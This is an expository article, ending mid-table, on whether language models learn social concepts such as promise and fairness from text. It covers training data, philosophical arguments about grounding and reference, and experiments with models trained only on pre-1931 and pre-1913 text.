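# Whether language models trained on text come to understand social and political concepts

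## What it would mean for a language model to understand society

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, much of which describes how people live together, such as histories, court reports, news, advice columns and arguments in comment threads. Philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists disagree about whether a program can come to understand social and political life this way, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

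Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether a promotion on her ward was fair. The ward needed a new charge nurse, and the manager passed her over for a man she had trained herself. She had worked on the ward for eleven years and he had worked there for four. Nobody advertised the post, and the manager and the man play football together on Sundays.

A definition of fairness is little help in this case. A promotion is an official act, so the hospital probably has a rule about advertising posts, and the manager may have broken it. Length of service and skill both count in most workplaces, and here they may favour different candidates. The football is a reason for suspicion, though it proves nothing. The manager may have believed that she did not want the job. She has told only her own side, she is probably hurt, and she may be deciding whether to complain. Two sensible advisers could consider all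 of this and still disagree, because one thinks a promotion is fair when the procedure was fair and the other thinks it is fair when the best nurse got the job.

Chatbots can answer questions about social and political concepts fluently. Whether they understand those concepts depends on what they learn in training and on what "understand" means.

### How developers make a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeats one exercise a vast number of times. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody labels sentences as true or actions as fair. The resulting base model continues text. For example, given the opening of a letter of complaint, it produces more of the letter.

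The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, are a well-documented example of what language models are trained on. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of one family of these models. The pretraining mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from web pages, 13.6 per cent from academic documents, 6.9 per cent from program code, and most of the rest from mathematics pages and papers. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent. The mix has no separate category for published books or newspapers, so an Olmo model learns about promotions and marriages mostly from ordinary web pages.

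The training text is also a heavily edited sample of the web. The developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents and kept 9.7 billion after discarding spam, duplicates and everything not in English. They then used a classifier to score each page for quality, with question-and-answer and chatbot material as examples of good text, and repeated the best-scoring pages several times. They gave extra weight to science, mathematics and software.

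Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example instructions with good answers. They then use preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request to make the better kind more probable. In the classic version, human raters decide which answer is better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on scored tasks. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a checking program gives the result a single number, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards outputs that earned a higher reward. Developers use this method especially for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues used the same base model to make a "Think" model, which reasons at length, and an "Instruct" model, which replies directly.

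The line between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Between the two stages, Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on another 100 billion tokens, of which roughly 6 per cent were instructions with answers and 8 per cent were worked chains of reasoning. Their "base" model had therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant behaviour. Researchers who compare a base model with its post-trained version to isolate what it learned from plain text need to know about such additions.

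For most widely used models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 items of disclosure about the flagship model each had in May 2025. The average score was 40.69. Scores were lowest for the properties of the training data, which covered its size, languages and subject matter, whether outsiders could access it, and whether anyone could replicate it. Companies earned an average of 15 per cent of the points in this area, and eight, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned none. Only IBM named the sources from which it licensed data. A claim that a commercial model learned its social competence "from text" therefore usually rests on an analogy with open models such as Olmo, and that analogy may be a poor one.

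### Four things "understanding" can mean

The simplest achievement is to recall a concept, for example by correctly defining favouritism when asked. Teachers routinely accept this kind of evidence from pupils, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why it works for people. The paper defines a concept as a set of rules that sorts things into cases and non-cases. "Haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems, whereas Lincoln's birth in 1809 is merely a fact. In principle, there are countless ways to wrongly sort the strings of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. But people go wrong in only a few structured ways, which a short test can rule out. Someone who defines a haiku correctly has almost certainly avoided the usual human mistakes.

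The inference from correct answers to understanding fails if a model can make mistakes that no person makes. For example, it might define a haiku perfectly and then miscount the syllables in the next line, which a teacher would not expect from a student. Exam questions written for people are therefore weaker evidence of understanding when a model answers them, even if it scores full marks.

Applying a concept to new cases requires more than recall. A model that can apply "favouritism" identifies it as a possible explanation in the nurse's story and predicts that the other nurses will now trust the manager less. It withdraws that explanation if told that an outside panel chose from anonymous files. Functional understanding consists of recall, application and correct inference, and a model could have it whether or not it has inner experience. Question-and-answer tests provide evidence of functional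 understanding if the questions are new to the model. This is hard to check from outside the companies that build the models. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, so that they know what it cannot have seen, or by examining a model's internal activations for information such as what a character in a story believes.

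Understanding can also involve meaning something by a word. A parrot can say "unfair" on cue without accusing anyone. For a person, the word has grounding, a connection to the practices and experiences it is about, such as being passed over, sharing out cake or sitting on an appointments panel. Some philosophers and linguists argue that no amount of exposure to the form of language can supply this connection. Test scores alone cannot refute them, because they claim that a model can score well without meaning anything by its words. Most of the evidence on this question is philosophical argument, though studies of models' internal workings are also relevant.

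Understanding a social concept is different from caring about it. Someone can know exactly what favouritism is and still practise it. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams described concepts such as "cruel" as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether the word applies depends on the facts, and if it does apply, that often gives someone a reason to act. But an atheist may recognise blasphemous remarks as reliably as a priest does and see no reason to avoid making them. For a model, the question is whether the concepts it applies correctly also influence what it does when another goal conflicts with them. Its conduct is better evidence of this than its answers to quiz questions. The relevant evidence comes from economic games, in which a model can gain by cheating or refusing to cooperate, and from the record of systems in use. Even good conduct leaves open whether caring involves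 any subjective experience for the model, but these experiments do not depend on settling that.

### What sets social concepts apart

Two people are married because others accept that a certain ceremony or signature makes them so, whereas granite was hard before anyone had a word for it. If everyone stopped accepting this, nothing about the couple themselves would make them married. The philosopher John Searle called such facts institutional facts and said that the rules behind them take the form "X counts as Y in context C". The blog essay *On Searle’s notion of institutional facts* (2019) illustrates his point with a note that counts as twenty pounds in the UK and with the rules of chess, which create the game, whereas ordinary rules only regulate something that already exists. Institutional facts also carry rights and duties. A new charge nurse, for example, can draw up the rota, and even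 the woman who trained him has to follow it.

Theorists disagree about how far such facts depend on language. Tieffenbach cites the philosopher Colin McGinn, who agreed with Searle that there is no marriage without the concept of marriage but denied that anyone need say the word once people have the concept and apply it to couples. Other theorists explain institutions as coordination rather than collective acceptance, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* traces to David Lewis. Roughly, each person goes along with a practice because everyone else is expected to. On all of these accounts, what people think and expect of one another is part of the fact. Such facts also depend heavily on context. Who can marry whom varies by country and decade, and a training corpus mixes these together, so to answer well a model has to work out the right context from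 a question that often leaves it out.

Rudeness is complicated in a different way, because calling a remark rude both describes it and criticises the speaker. Williams called such concepts "thick", in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which carry little description. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the description and the criticism cannot be separated. She held that if you accept that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, you cannot consistently deny that it is rude. The first statement seems purely descriptive and the second seems to be a judgement, so a fact seems to entail a value.

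The common reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* models on an argument by R. M. Hare, applies the same inference to a word whose values many people reject: "This is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd." Plenty of people accept the first half and condemn nothing. A defender of Foot can answer that they are like someone who admits a fruit is a dried plum but refuses to call it a prune, which changes nothing about the fruit. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only part of how people use it. In a test, correctly labeling behavior "rude" therefore shows that a model grasps when people apply the word, but not whether or how much the disapproval affects the model's own conduct.

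Thick concepts are also local to particular societies. Concepts of courage may differ from one society to another, and "chaste" belongs to a kind of sexual morality that not every society shares. A corpus filtered to English, as Olmo 3's was, will represent some of these moralities far better than others.

People disagree about the concept of democracy itself. Suppose an elected government with a large majority dismisses the judges who ruled against it. One observer calls this democracy at work because the majority got what it voted for, while another calls it the end of democracy because nobody can now hold the government to the law. They may agree on every fact about the election and the judges. A concept is contested when people continue to dispute its correct use in this way. Counting how often writers use the word in each sense would not settle which observer is right.

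In *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026) treat an ideology as a network of values, attitudes, beliefs and the reasons given for those beliefs, which a group shares and regards as fitting together. People learn ideologies and fight over them largely in language, and the boundaries between ideologies shift in the process. The paper compares two social-media posts from 2020, both against racism. The first complains that white people are lumped together, and the second calls for collective change. Joseph, Williams and Lazer interpret the first as part of a "colour-blind" outlook on which the United States has largely moved past race, and the second as part of an outlook that blames inequality mainly on structural conditions. A reader who knew only the dictionary entry for "racism" would miss most of the difference between the posts.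 Competence with a contested concept includes knowing its rival uses and what each side thinks is at stake, and a test with one correct answer per question is badly suited to measuring that.

### Many values and one score

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), value pluralists hold that there are several distinct values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one value, such as happiness, and that friendship or liberty matters only so far as it contributes to that value. Pluralism is therefore different from the fact that people disagree about values such as fairness. Two monists can disagree about what the one value is, and a person with nobody to disagree with could still face a conflict between distinct values. Pluralism also does not imply relativism, the view that all value systems are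 equally true.

The pluralists' best-known argument is about regret. Suppose the hospital manager was right to promote the younger man, who was the better nurse, over a loyal colleague. The manager may still reasonably regret what he did to that colleague. His regret makes sense if loyalty and skill are different goods, but it is hard to explain if they are amounts of a single good, since he chose the larger amount. Monists can reply that their theory is simpler, and that it already allows people to think in terms of many values day to day when that leads to better results. Pluralists also have to explain how anyone compares values that have no common measure, which is how some philosophers describe liberty and equality. Some pluralists think this problem is less severe because distinct values can still be ranked.

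This old argument bears on the two ways of training a model. Suppose that of every hundred people who comment on the nurse's story, 55 write that the promotion was unfair, 30 that it was fair and 15 that it depends on facts she has left out. Pretraining pushes a model to match those proportions, because a model that puts all its probability on "unfair" will predict the other 45 comments badly. If the comments are replaced with a scorer that gives "unfair" the highest mark, training that only raises the score pushes the model to produce "unfair" every time. Both procedures optimise the model, the first to predict what many people write and the second to get the highest score from whatever does the scoring.

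Training a model to predict text can neglect some values, while training it on scores can leave room for several. The 55, 30 and 15 reflect how often people happened to post each position in a disagreement, so a consideration that few people write about will get little probability however much it matters. The manager's regret appears in the data only if somebody wrote about a regret like his. A scorer can give its top mark to an answer that sets out both sides. Scores can also influence which text a model learns to predict. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures of data and measured each on a set of benchmark tasks. For the main run, they used the results to choose the mixture with the best predicted average.

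## Arguments about whether text alone can teach social concepts

The best-known argument that a language model cannot learn what words mean comes from two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or sounds. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

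1. A language model trains only on form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. People use expressions to convey "communicative intents", which are about things such as coconuts and debts.
3. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
4. Strings of text alone do not contain enough information for a learner to work out what they relate to.
5. So a system that trains only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

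Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, each alone on an island, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions, the octopus can reply that it is a great idea, but it doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. Later she writes that a bear is attacking her and that she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to offer, and that its earlier replies made sense to her only because she supplied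 the meaning herself.

A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this criticism its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that combines linguistic forms from its training data according to how they usually occur together, without any reference to meaning.

The octopus story combines a prediction with a philosophical claim. The prediction is that the octopus will eventually fail to pass as a human. This looks doubtful for a learner with enough text, since current chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though many of them were also trained on images. The philosophical claim is that even an octopus that always passed as a human would not know what a bear is, and the chatbots' good advice does not refute this.

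Suppose the islanders also make promises. The octopus can never observe whether an islander keeps a promise to keep the signal fire burning, but it can observe whether an islander keeps a promise to send a message every evening. It can also observe how the other islander reacts when a message is missing, which excuses she accepts, and whether she trusts the next promise less. Much of promising, unlike any part of a coconut, takes place in the messages sent through the cable.

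### Grounding and the Chinese room

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a worry similar to Bender and Koller's. He asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, as opposed to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more symbols. In his solution, only some words have to be learned through direct contact with the things they describe. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by seeing them can learn "zebra" from a description.

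Promises have no characteristic look, so "promise", like "zebra", would have to be learned through other words. A teacher could try to build it out of "say", "do", "later" and "owe", but "owe" has no look either. People presumably ground "owe" in the experience of owing things to others and being owed things themselves.

John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment (1980) to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. He might hand out the characters for "I promise to pay you" without knowing he had said anything about paying. Searle thought that adding cameras would only give the man more symbols. Bender and Koller make a weaker claim. As Moore (2022) points out in *Language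 Models Understand Us, Poorly*, they allow that a model could learn meaning if its training tied words to images.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt that adding images would solve the problem, because they hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their account, a model's internal states refer if learning has selected them for carrying information that guides successful behaviour, and a model that takes in pixels might still represent only patterns of pixels. Pictures would help very little with "promise" in any case, because photographs of people promising look like photographs of people talking.

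### Concepts that consist partly of language

The main reply specific to social concepts draws on Searle's own account of institutional facts, such as marriages and money. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) summarises his view that such facts depend on declarations, which are acts of speech that bring about what they state. A law is itself a text. Similarly, saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise, whereas naming a physical object doesn't create it. A model trained on statutes, contracts, vows and quarrels therefore processes some of what institutions consist of, as well as descriptions of them.

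Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, take this line of thought furthest. They treat values and social categories as "social objects", which exist through the history of what a society's members have said and done with them. On their theory, the concept of fairness is everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, such as impartiality or a standard for judging behaviour. They think that all written text, taken together, is at least a very good model of these links, so a language model that approximates it has grasped morality "in concept", even before post-training. They regard the lack of a body as close to an advantage, because bodily experience is particular to one person while social concepts are shared.

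Their claim is strongest for concepts whose truth is, in their phrase, "determinate in language". Their clearest example is gender, where they hold that what people say about themselves should override what an observer infers from their appearance. Moore, one of the three, had argued a year earlier that text leaves much of the physical world unspecified, such as whether a tower will fall if someone removes a particular block. The two papers are compatible if text is a good source on social concepts such as fairness even though it is a poor one on how physical objects behave.

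However, a concept can consist partly of language without being learnable from language. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, survives only as writing and nobody can read it, although very little of it survives and a larger corpus might help. Electrons contain no language, yet most people learn whatever they know about them from words. How well text can teach a practice depends on how much information about the practice the text contains, and even a practice made of words may not leave enough in text to learn it.

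A promise takes some words or a nod, a speaker who is in earnest, a hearer who wants the thing done, and time in which the speaker does it or fails to. An actor on stage can say the same sentence, and so can a man with a gun to his head. A model can learn to tell these cases apart only if writers recorded the circumstances near the words. They often did, in stage directions, court judgments about duress and novels about broken engagements. They rarely recorded ordinary kept promises, such as a neighbour coming round on Tuesday as agreed, so a corpus probably makes promises look less reliable than they are. If Colin McGinn is right that a marriage can exist without anybody saying the word, some institutions may leave even less trace in text.

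Pock and colleagues admit a version of this problem. Their conclusion holds only if the training text faithfully represents society, and they concede that cultures with strong oral traditions are outweighed by others. The selection of text matters for literate societies too. Ceresa and Ceresa report that the proceedings of the European Parliament make up less than one per cent by weight of the Pile, a well-documented open training corpus. The Pile's developers left out the record of debates in the US Congress because it contained racist and xenophobic material. That decision is understandable, but it excluded a large record of people using "justice" and "democracy" in arguments with real stakes.

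It is also unclear how much of the conclusion follows from the definition of a concept. If a concept is a network of links, then a system that learns the links has the concept, and Bender and Koller's question about what lies outside the network does not arise. Pock and colleagues say openly that their theory does away with "real" referents. Someone who thinks that fairness is about who actually got the cake will want a separate argument for removing them.

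### Meaning as use

One argument that text alone might teach social concepts starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later view that, for most purposes, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Other philosophers developed this into the view that a word gets its meaning from the inferences people draw to and from it. For example, if Ana promises to drive Ben to hospital on Tuesday, it follows that she ought to drive him unless he releases her, but not that she will. She has an excuse if her car breaks down, but not if she stays home to watch a film. If she fails to turn up, Ben may complain that she let him down, which he couldn't say of a stranger who had promised him nothing. If knowing these things is knowing what "promise" means, a learner with access only to text seems to have a fair chance of learning it.

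Even philosophers who think meaning requires more than inference accept that a model can learn inferences. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, note that a language model's isolation from the world casts doubt on the links between its words and things, whereas links between words are what language models specialize in.

The standard objection is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water". Yet the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so the inferences cannot have fixed what it referred to. The objection is much less troubling for "promise", because promises, unlike water, have no hidden composition. If people in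 another society drew all our inferences from "promise" and also acted on them, it is hard to see what could make their promises different from ours.

But a text predictor falls short in acting on them. Wilfrid Sellars, who did much to develop the inferential view, distinguished moves within language from moves into it (seeing rain and saying "it's raining") and moves out of it (saying "I'll go now" and going). Ana makes a move out of language when she gets the car out on Tuesday morning, and such actions are as much a part of the use of "promise" as inferences are. A base model can only describe such moves. A chatbot that can send email or book a taxi can make a few of them, so this limitation depends on how people deploy a model as well as how they train it.

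Moore objects on different grounds, arguing that reliable use of a word is necessary for understanding it but may not be enough evidence of understanding. An enormous lookup table that paired every possible input with a sensible reply would use "promise" faultlessly, but few people would say that it understood anything. He thinks it would be enough to have an internal representation sufficiently similar to the one the speaker intended. By this standard, someone who blurts out a correct answer without thinking has not understood the question. People can usually skip this check with one another because they can assume that their minds are alike.

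### Borrowing reference from other speakers

People often talk about things they know almost nothing about. Putnam's example is a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "that's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does because she defers to other people in her community who can tell the trees apart. Tyler Burge made a similar point with a man who complains of arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for joints, so the man is wrong about arthritis, even though his own idea of it fits the condition in his thigh. Someone who believes that spoken contracts are never binding is wrong about contracts in the same way.

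Saul Kripke described how a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that leads back to the thing it names. Philosophers call such views externalist because they hold that what a word is about depends on facts outside the speaker's head. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), externalism implies that it is a mistake to look in a system's internal computation for what its words are about.

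Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models with the example of a character called Luke. The only sentence Luke has read about the mathematician Peano wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything. Luke has no more experience of Peano than the ants have, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence also receives a string with that history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Bender and Koller leave the history out when they talk of "form alone". They do not claim to have shown that models belong to the community,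 but they think this is the question to ask, and that experience of coconuts is irrelevant.

They also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and gradually learns to chat through it. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can talk about the outside world. By the same reasoning, he could surely make a promise, at least to write back tomorrow. But a sceptic may suspect that people accept this so easily because Izzy is human.

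Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke required more than a history of use. Whoever picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is an open question whether a model intends anything. Without intentions, Ostertag argues, the history of a word leaves too many candidates for what it refers to. Whenever people applied "water" to water, oxygen was also present, because water contains oxygen, so the history alone cannot explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. The same problem arises for "promise". Every promise in the history of the word was also a communication, and most were also forecasts of what the speaker would do. They were promises because people took the speaker to have accepted an obligation, so explaining what the word refers to again requires appealing to people's attitudes.

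Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, rely on intentions even more heavily. In one of their cases, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says that it is a bat, meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her audience naturally understood it differently. They argue that every expression needs intentions to fix its meaning and that models have none of the right kind. "Promise" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a commitment or a sign of future success. On their view, a chatbot's "promise" has neither meaning, though they accept that readers can acquire true beliefs from its output.

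Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention may be very slight. Small children refer to things successfully even though they could not explain what a speech community is. An implicit tendency to use words as others do might be enough, though whether models have one is a hard question in the philosophy of mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more cautious, warning that merely inheriting a causal link to human linguistic practice might not be enough for grounding. Mandelkern and Linzen summarise Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) as arguing that models are outside our speech community, but that their words still refer because models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

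Even if deference is enough for a model's words to refer, that would show little about whether the model understands social concepts, because functional understanding also requires getting things right about what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words stand in the relation that connects words to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that relation. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke is badly informed about him. Similarly, a model's word "promise" might refer to promises even if the model treated every promise as lapsing at midnight.

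### Civic words and the people who say them

Ceresa and Ceresa accept that institutions consist partly of language, but they think a predictor of text misses what makes civic language civic. Their example is "I sentence you to ten years", which has force because a judge says it to a defendant, under a law, in a court whose orders other officials will carry out. In training, a judicial ruling and a forum post about sentencing are both just text to predict. The missing grounding is social rather than sensory. It consists of roles, obligations and accountability, which they argue belong to the situation in which someone speaks, not to the words. They thus apply Bender and Koller's argument to the same concepts that the reply from institutional facts was meant to exempt from it.

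People who doubt that text alone can teach social concepts expect models to make practical mistakes. For example, after a fight at school, a student asks what to do, a teacher asks how to document it, and the principal asks what punishments the district's policy permits. A model might answer each of them fluently and still confuse the kinds of guidance they need, for instance by treating the policy as optional advice.

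"Promise" suits their argument well. A shopkeeper who writes "I promise you a refund by Friday" gives the customer a claim to the money, but a base model that continues a made-up letter with the same words gives nobody a claim to anything. If the shop's customer service chatbot writes those words, a customer may well expect a refund, but from the shop rather than the chatbot. The octopus is a harder case, because if it sends "I promise to write this evening" and then writes, and the islander has come to rely on it, it has done most of what a person does in keeping a promise.

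This argument is about participation, but someone can understand a practice without being able to take part in it. Most people who understand "I sentence you to ten years" have never been judges. A historian can explain exactly how a Roman citizen bound himself by a formal question and answer, though nobody can do so today because the institution no longer exists. Ceresa and Ceresa could respond that the historian has made and broken other promises and reasons from those, whereas a model has never owed anybody anything. This is the earlier worry about grounding "owe", and it has some force. But if the missing experience matters for functional understanding, the model should make a wrong inference somewhere because of it.

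One of their claims, about functional understanding, is that models do not reliably keep track of who is speaking in what role. Their experiment does little to support it. They gave three fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 pairs of prompts that differed by a single word. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be, for example, a "communal" or an "independent" person, then described an everyday scene, such as a neighbour losing a spouse. They used the differences in the model's internal activations to find a direction running from one word to the other, and measured where 35 neutral scenarios fell along it, with 0 at the "independent" end and 1 at the "communal" end. On Meta's Llama 2, "communal", which stood in for role, scored −0.047, while honesty, measured the same way, scored 0.707.

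This measures the attitude a model adopts by default, and Ceresa and Ceresa say themselves that it does not measure what a model can do. The prompts deliberately contained no institutional vocabulary, and "communal" describes a temperament rather than an office such as judge. The scores also depend heavily on the word at the other end of the scale. "Obligated", the study's closest term to having made a promise, scored 0.219 on Llama 2 against "independent" but 0.673 against "procedural". A better test would give a model the same sentence from a principal and from a student and see whether it drew different conclusions about what anyone now had to do.

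### What experiments could settle

Bender and Koller's claim that text contains too little information can be tested if "meaning" includes functional understanding. Researchers can train a model on text alone and give it unfamiliar promises, such as one made in jest, one made under threat, and one the hearer never wanted. If the model sorts them as people do and infers the right consequences, the text contained enough information for that much. Researchers could also add images to the training and see which concepts the model handles better. If social concepts are a special case, images should help more with "coconut" than with "promise". They could test how far the concession about oral cultures extends by comparing how well the model handles practices people write about constantly and practices they mostly pass on by word of mouth.

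The dispute about deference is also partly empirical. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls for experiments on whether models can meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions for deferring to human speakers. Researchers could tell a model that lawyers count some spoken agreements as contracts and see whether it treats its earlier usage as a mistake about contracts or as a different sense of the word. To address Moore's lookup table, they can check whether a model internally represents the situation that a text describes. These tests would not show whether a model that understands promises would keep them.

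Other disagreements would remain whatever the results of these tests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that meaning requires intentions of a kind that models lack, so they could still hold that a model's sentences mean nothing even if it passed every test. An externalist who thinks that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to could hold that the word "promise" refers to promises when a model uses it, even if that model failed all the tests.

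## Models trained only on old books, newspapers and reference works

A chatbot that gives sensible advice about when a guest should leave a dinner party may have pieced it together from many accounts of dinner parties, or it may have been trained on a web page that answered that exact question. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, removes much of this doubt. If its training text ends in 1930 and it does well on a test written in 2018, it must have learned how from older text.

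Training models only on old books, newspapers and reference works is the most direct test of what models can learn from text, because the experimenter knows roughly what the training text contains. Researchers can also train two models of the same design on different texts, so that any difference in their answers about, say, marriage comes from the texts. Like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, these models learn from text alone.

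### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They knew of no larger model trained only on old text. They chose the cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

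Levine and colleagues also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. It did better on standard tests overall, mainly because it had learned more facts. When they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding and of handling numbers. A model apparently doesn't need web text to become competent with language, though these tests don't specifically measure understanding of social concepts.

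The developers needed example questions and answers to turn the base model into a conversation partner, but modern examples would have taught it modern manners. They therefore extracted examples from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopaedias. One was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859. This keeps the chat version consistent with its period, but it also means that the developers trained it directly on social rules. If it knows how to decline an invitation, that is weaker evidence of what a model learns from predicting text alone.

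Modern models also helped train the chat version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was the judge in its preference training. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The developers then trained talkie on conversations it had held with another Claude model. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. A judge that can change the layout of an answer could also change its moral tone. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post with the same title as the developers' report, concludes that the base model is built purely from out-of-copyright text but the chat model isn't. The base model is therefore better evidence of what old text teaches.

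### Talkie's moral verdicts

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested talkie's social outlook in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned twelve moral questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. A 1936 question, for example, became a sentence about a married woman who takes a paying job although her husband can support the household, with the verdict left blank. They had talkie complete each sentence 25 times and chose one completion to represent the model, giving weight to the most common verdict.

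Talkie and GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, took opposite sides on ten of the twelve issues. Talkie's completions called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Some of its answers supported spanking a child and others opposed it.

The ten-out-of-twelve result is weak evidence about morality in general, since Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, some of them because public opinion had changed so much. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as training data, so talkie's web-trained counterpart would have made a fairer comparison. In 94 of 300 early samples, GPT-5.5 did not take a side, so the researchers allowed it only answers that took one.

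Polls from the period would be a better check, but Gallup's begin only in 1935. On the eight items that came from Gallup, talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, where a coin toss would average four. Some of those polls date from the 1960s, by which time opinion may have changed, so the three mismatches don't show that talkie misrepresents the opinion of 1930, though nobody has shown that it is accurate either.

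The reasons given for the verdicts need similar care, because the researchers kept only completions in which the reason was coherent and did more than repeat the verdict. When they simply added "because" to a sentence, talkie tended to restate its verdict as the reason. The published reasons show what the model can produce, but a typical sample may be worse.

In an experiment with 240 people, some of those who chatted with talkie challenged it for endorsing equality in the abstract while judging particular groups harshly. This inconsistency could be a failure of reasoning, or it could accurately reflect the corpus, since plenty of writers in 1930 praised equality and defended segregation. It is also unclear how much modern training influenced these answers, because Yakura and colleagues describe the model as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another.

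### A stricter model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern text out of the training data. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98 per cent of the text is books from Harvard Library, and the rest includes small amounts of parliamentary debate, scientific writing and London trial records. The developers removed later additions to the pages, namely library stamps, catalogue numbers, editors' credits and web addresses.

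They also limited the vocabulary of the instruction training. Every example answer had to come from a particular pre-1913 passage and could contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A checking program threw out any answer that broke the rule. Some answers are verbatim speeches from the House of Commons or the Lords. The standard for a good answer is still partly modern, because Claude wrote the questions to fit the first thousand answers, which people then reviewed, and a modern language model helped to choose which answers were good enough to keep.

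Luo and colleagues measured common sense about everyday life with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short scene, so guessing would score 25 per cent. They first removed scenes on modern topics, leaving topics like cooking, fishing and family life. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining scenes in older prose, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth instead.

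| Model | Training text up to | Modern wording (%) | Older wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
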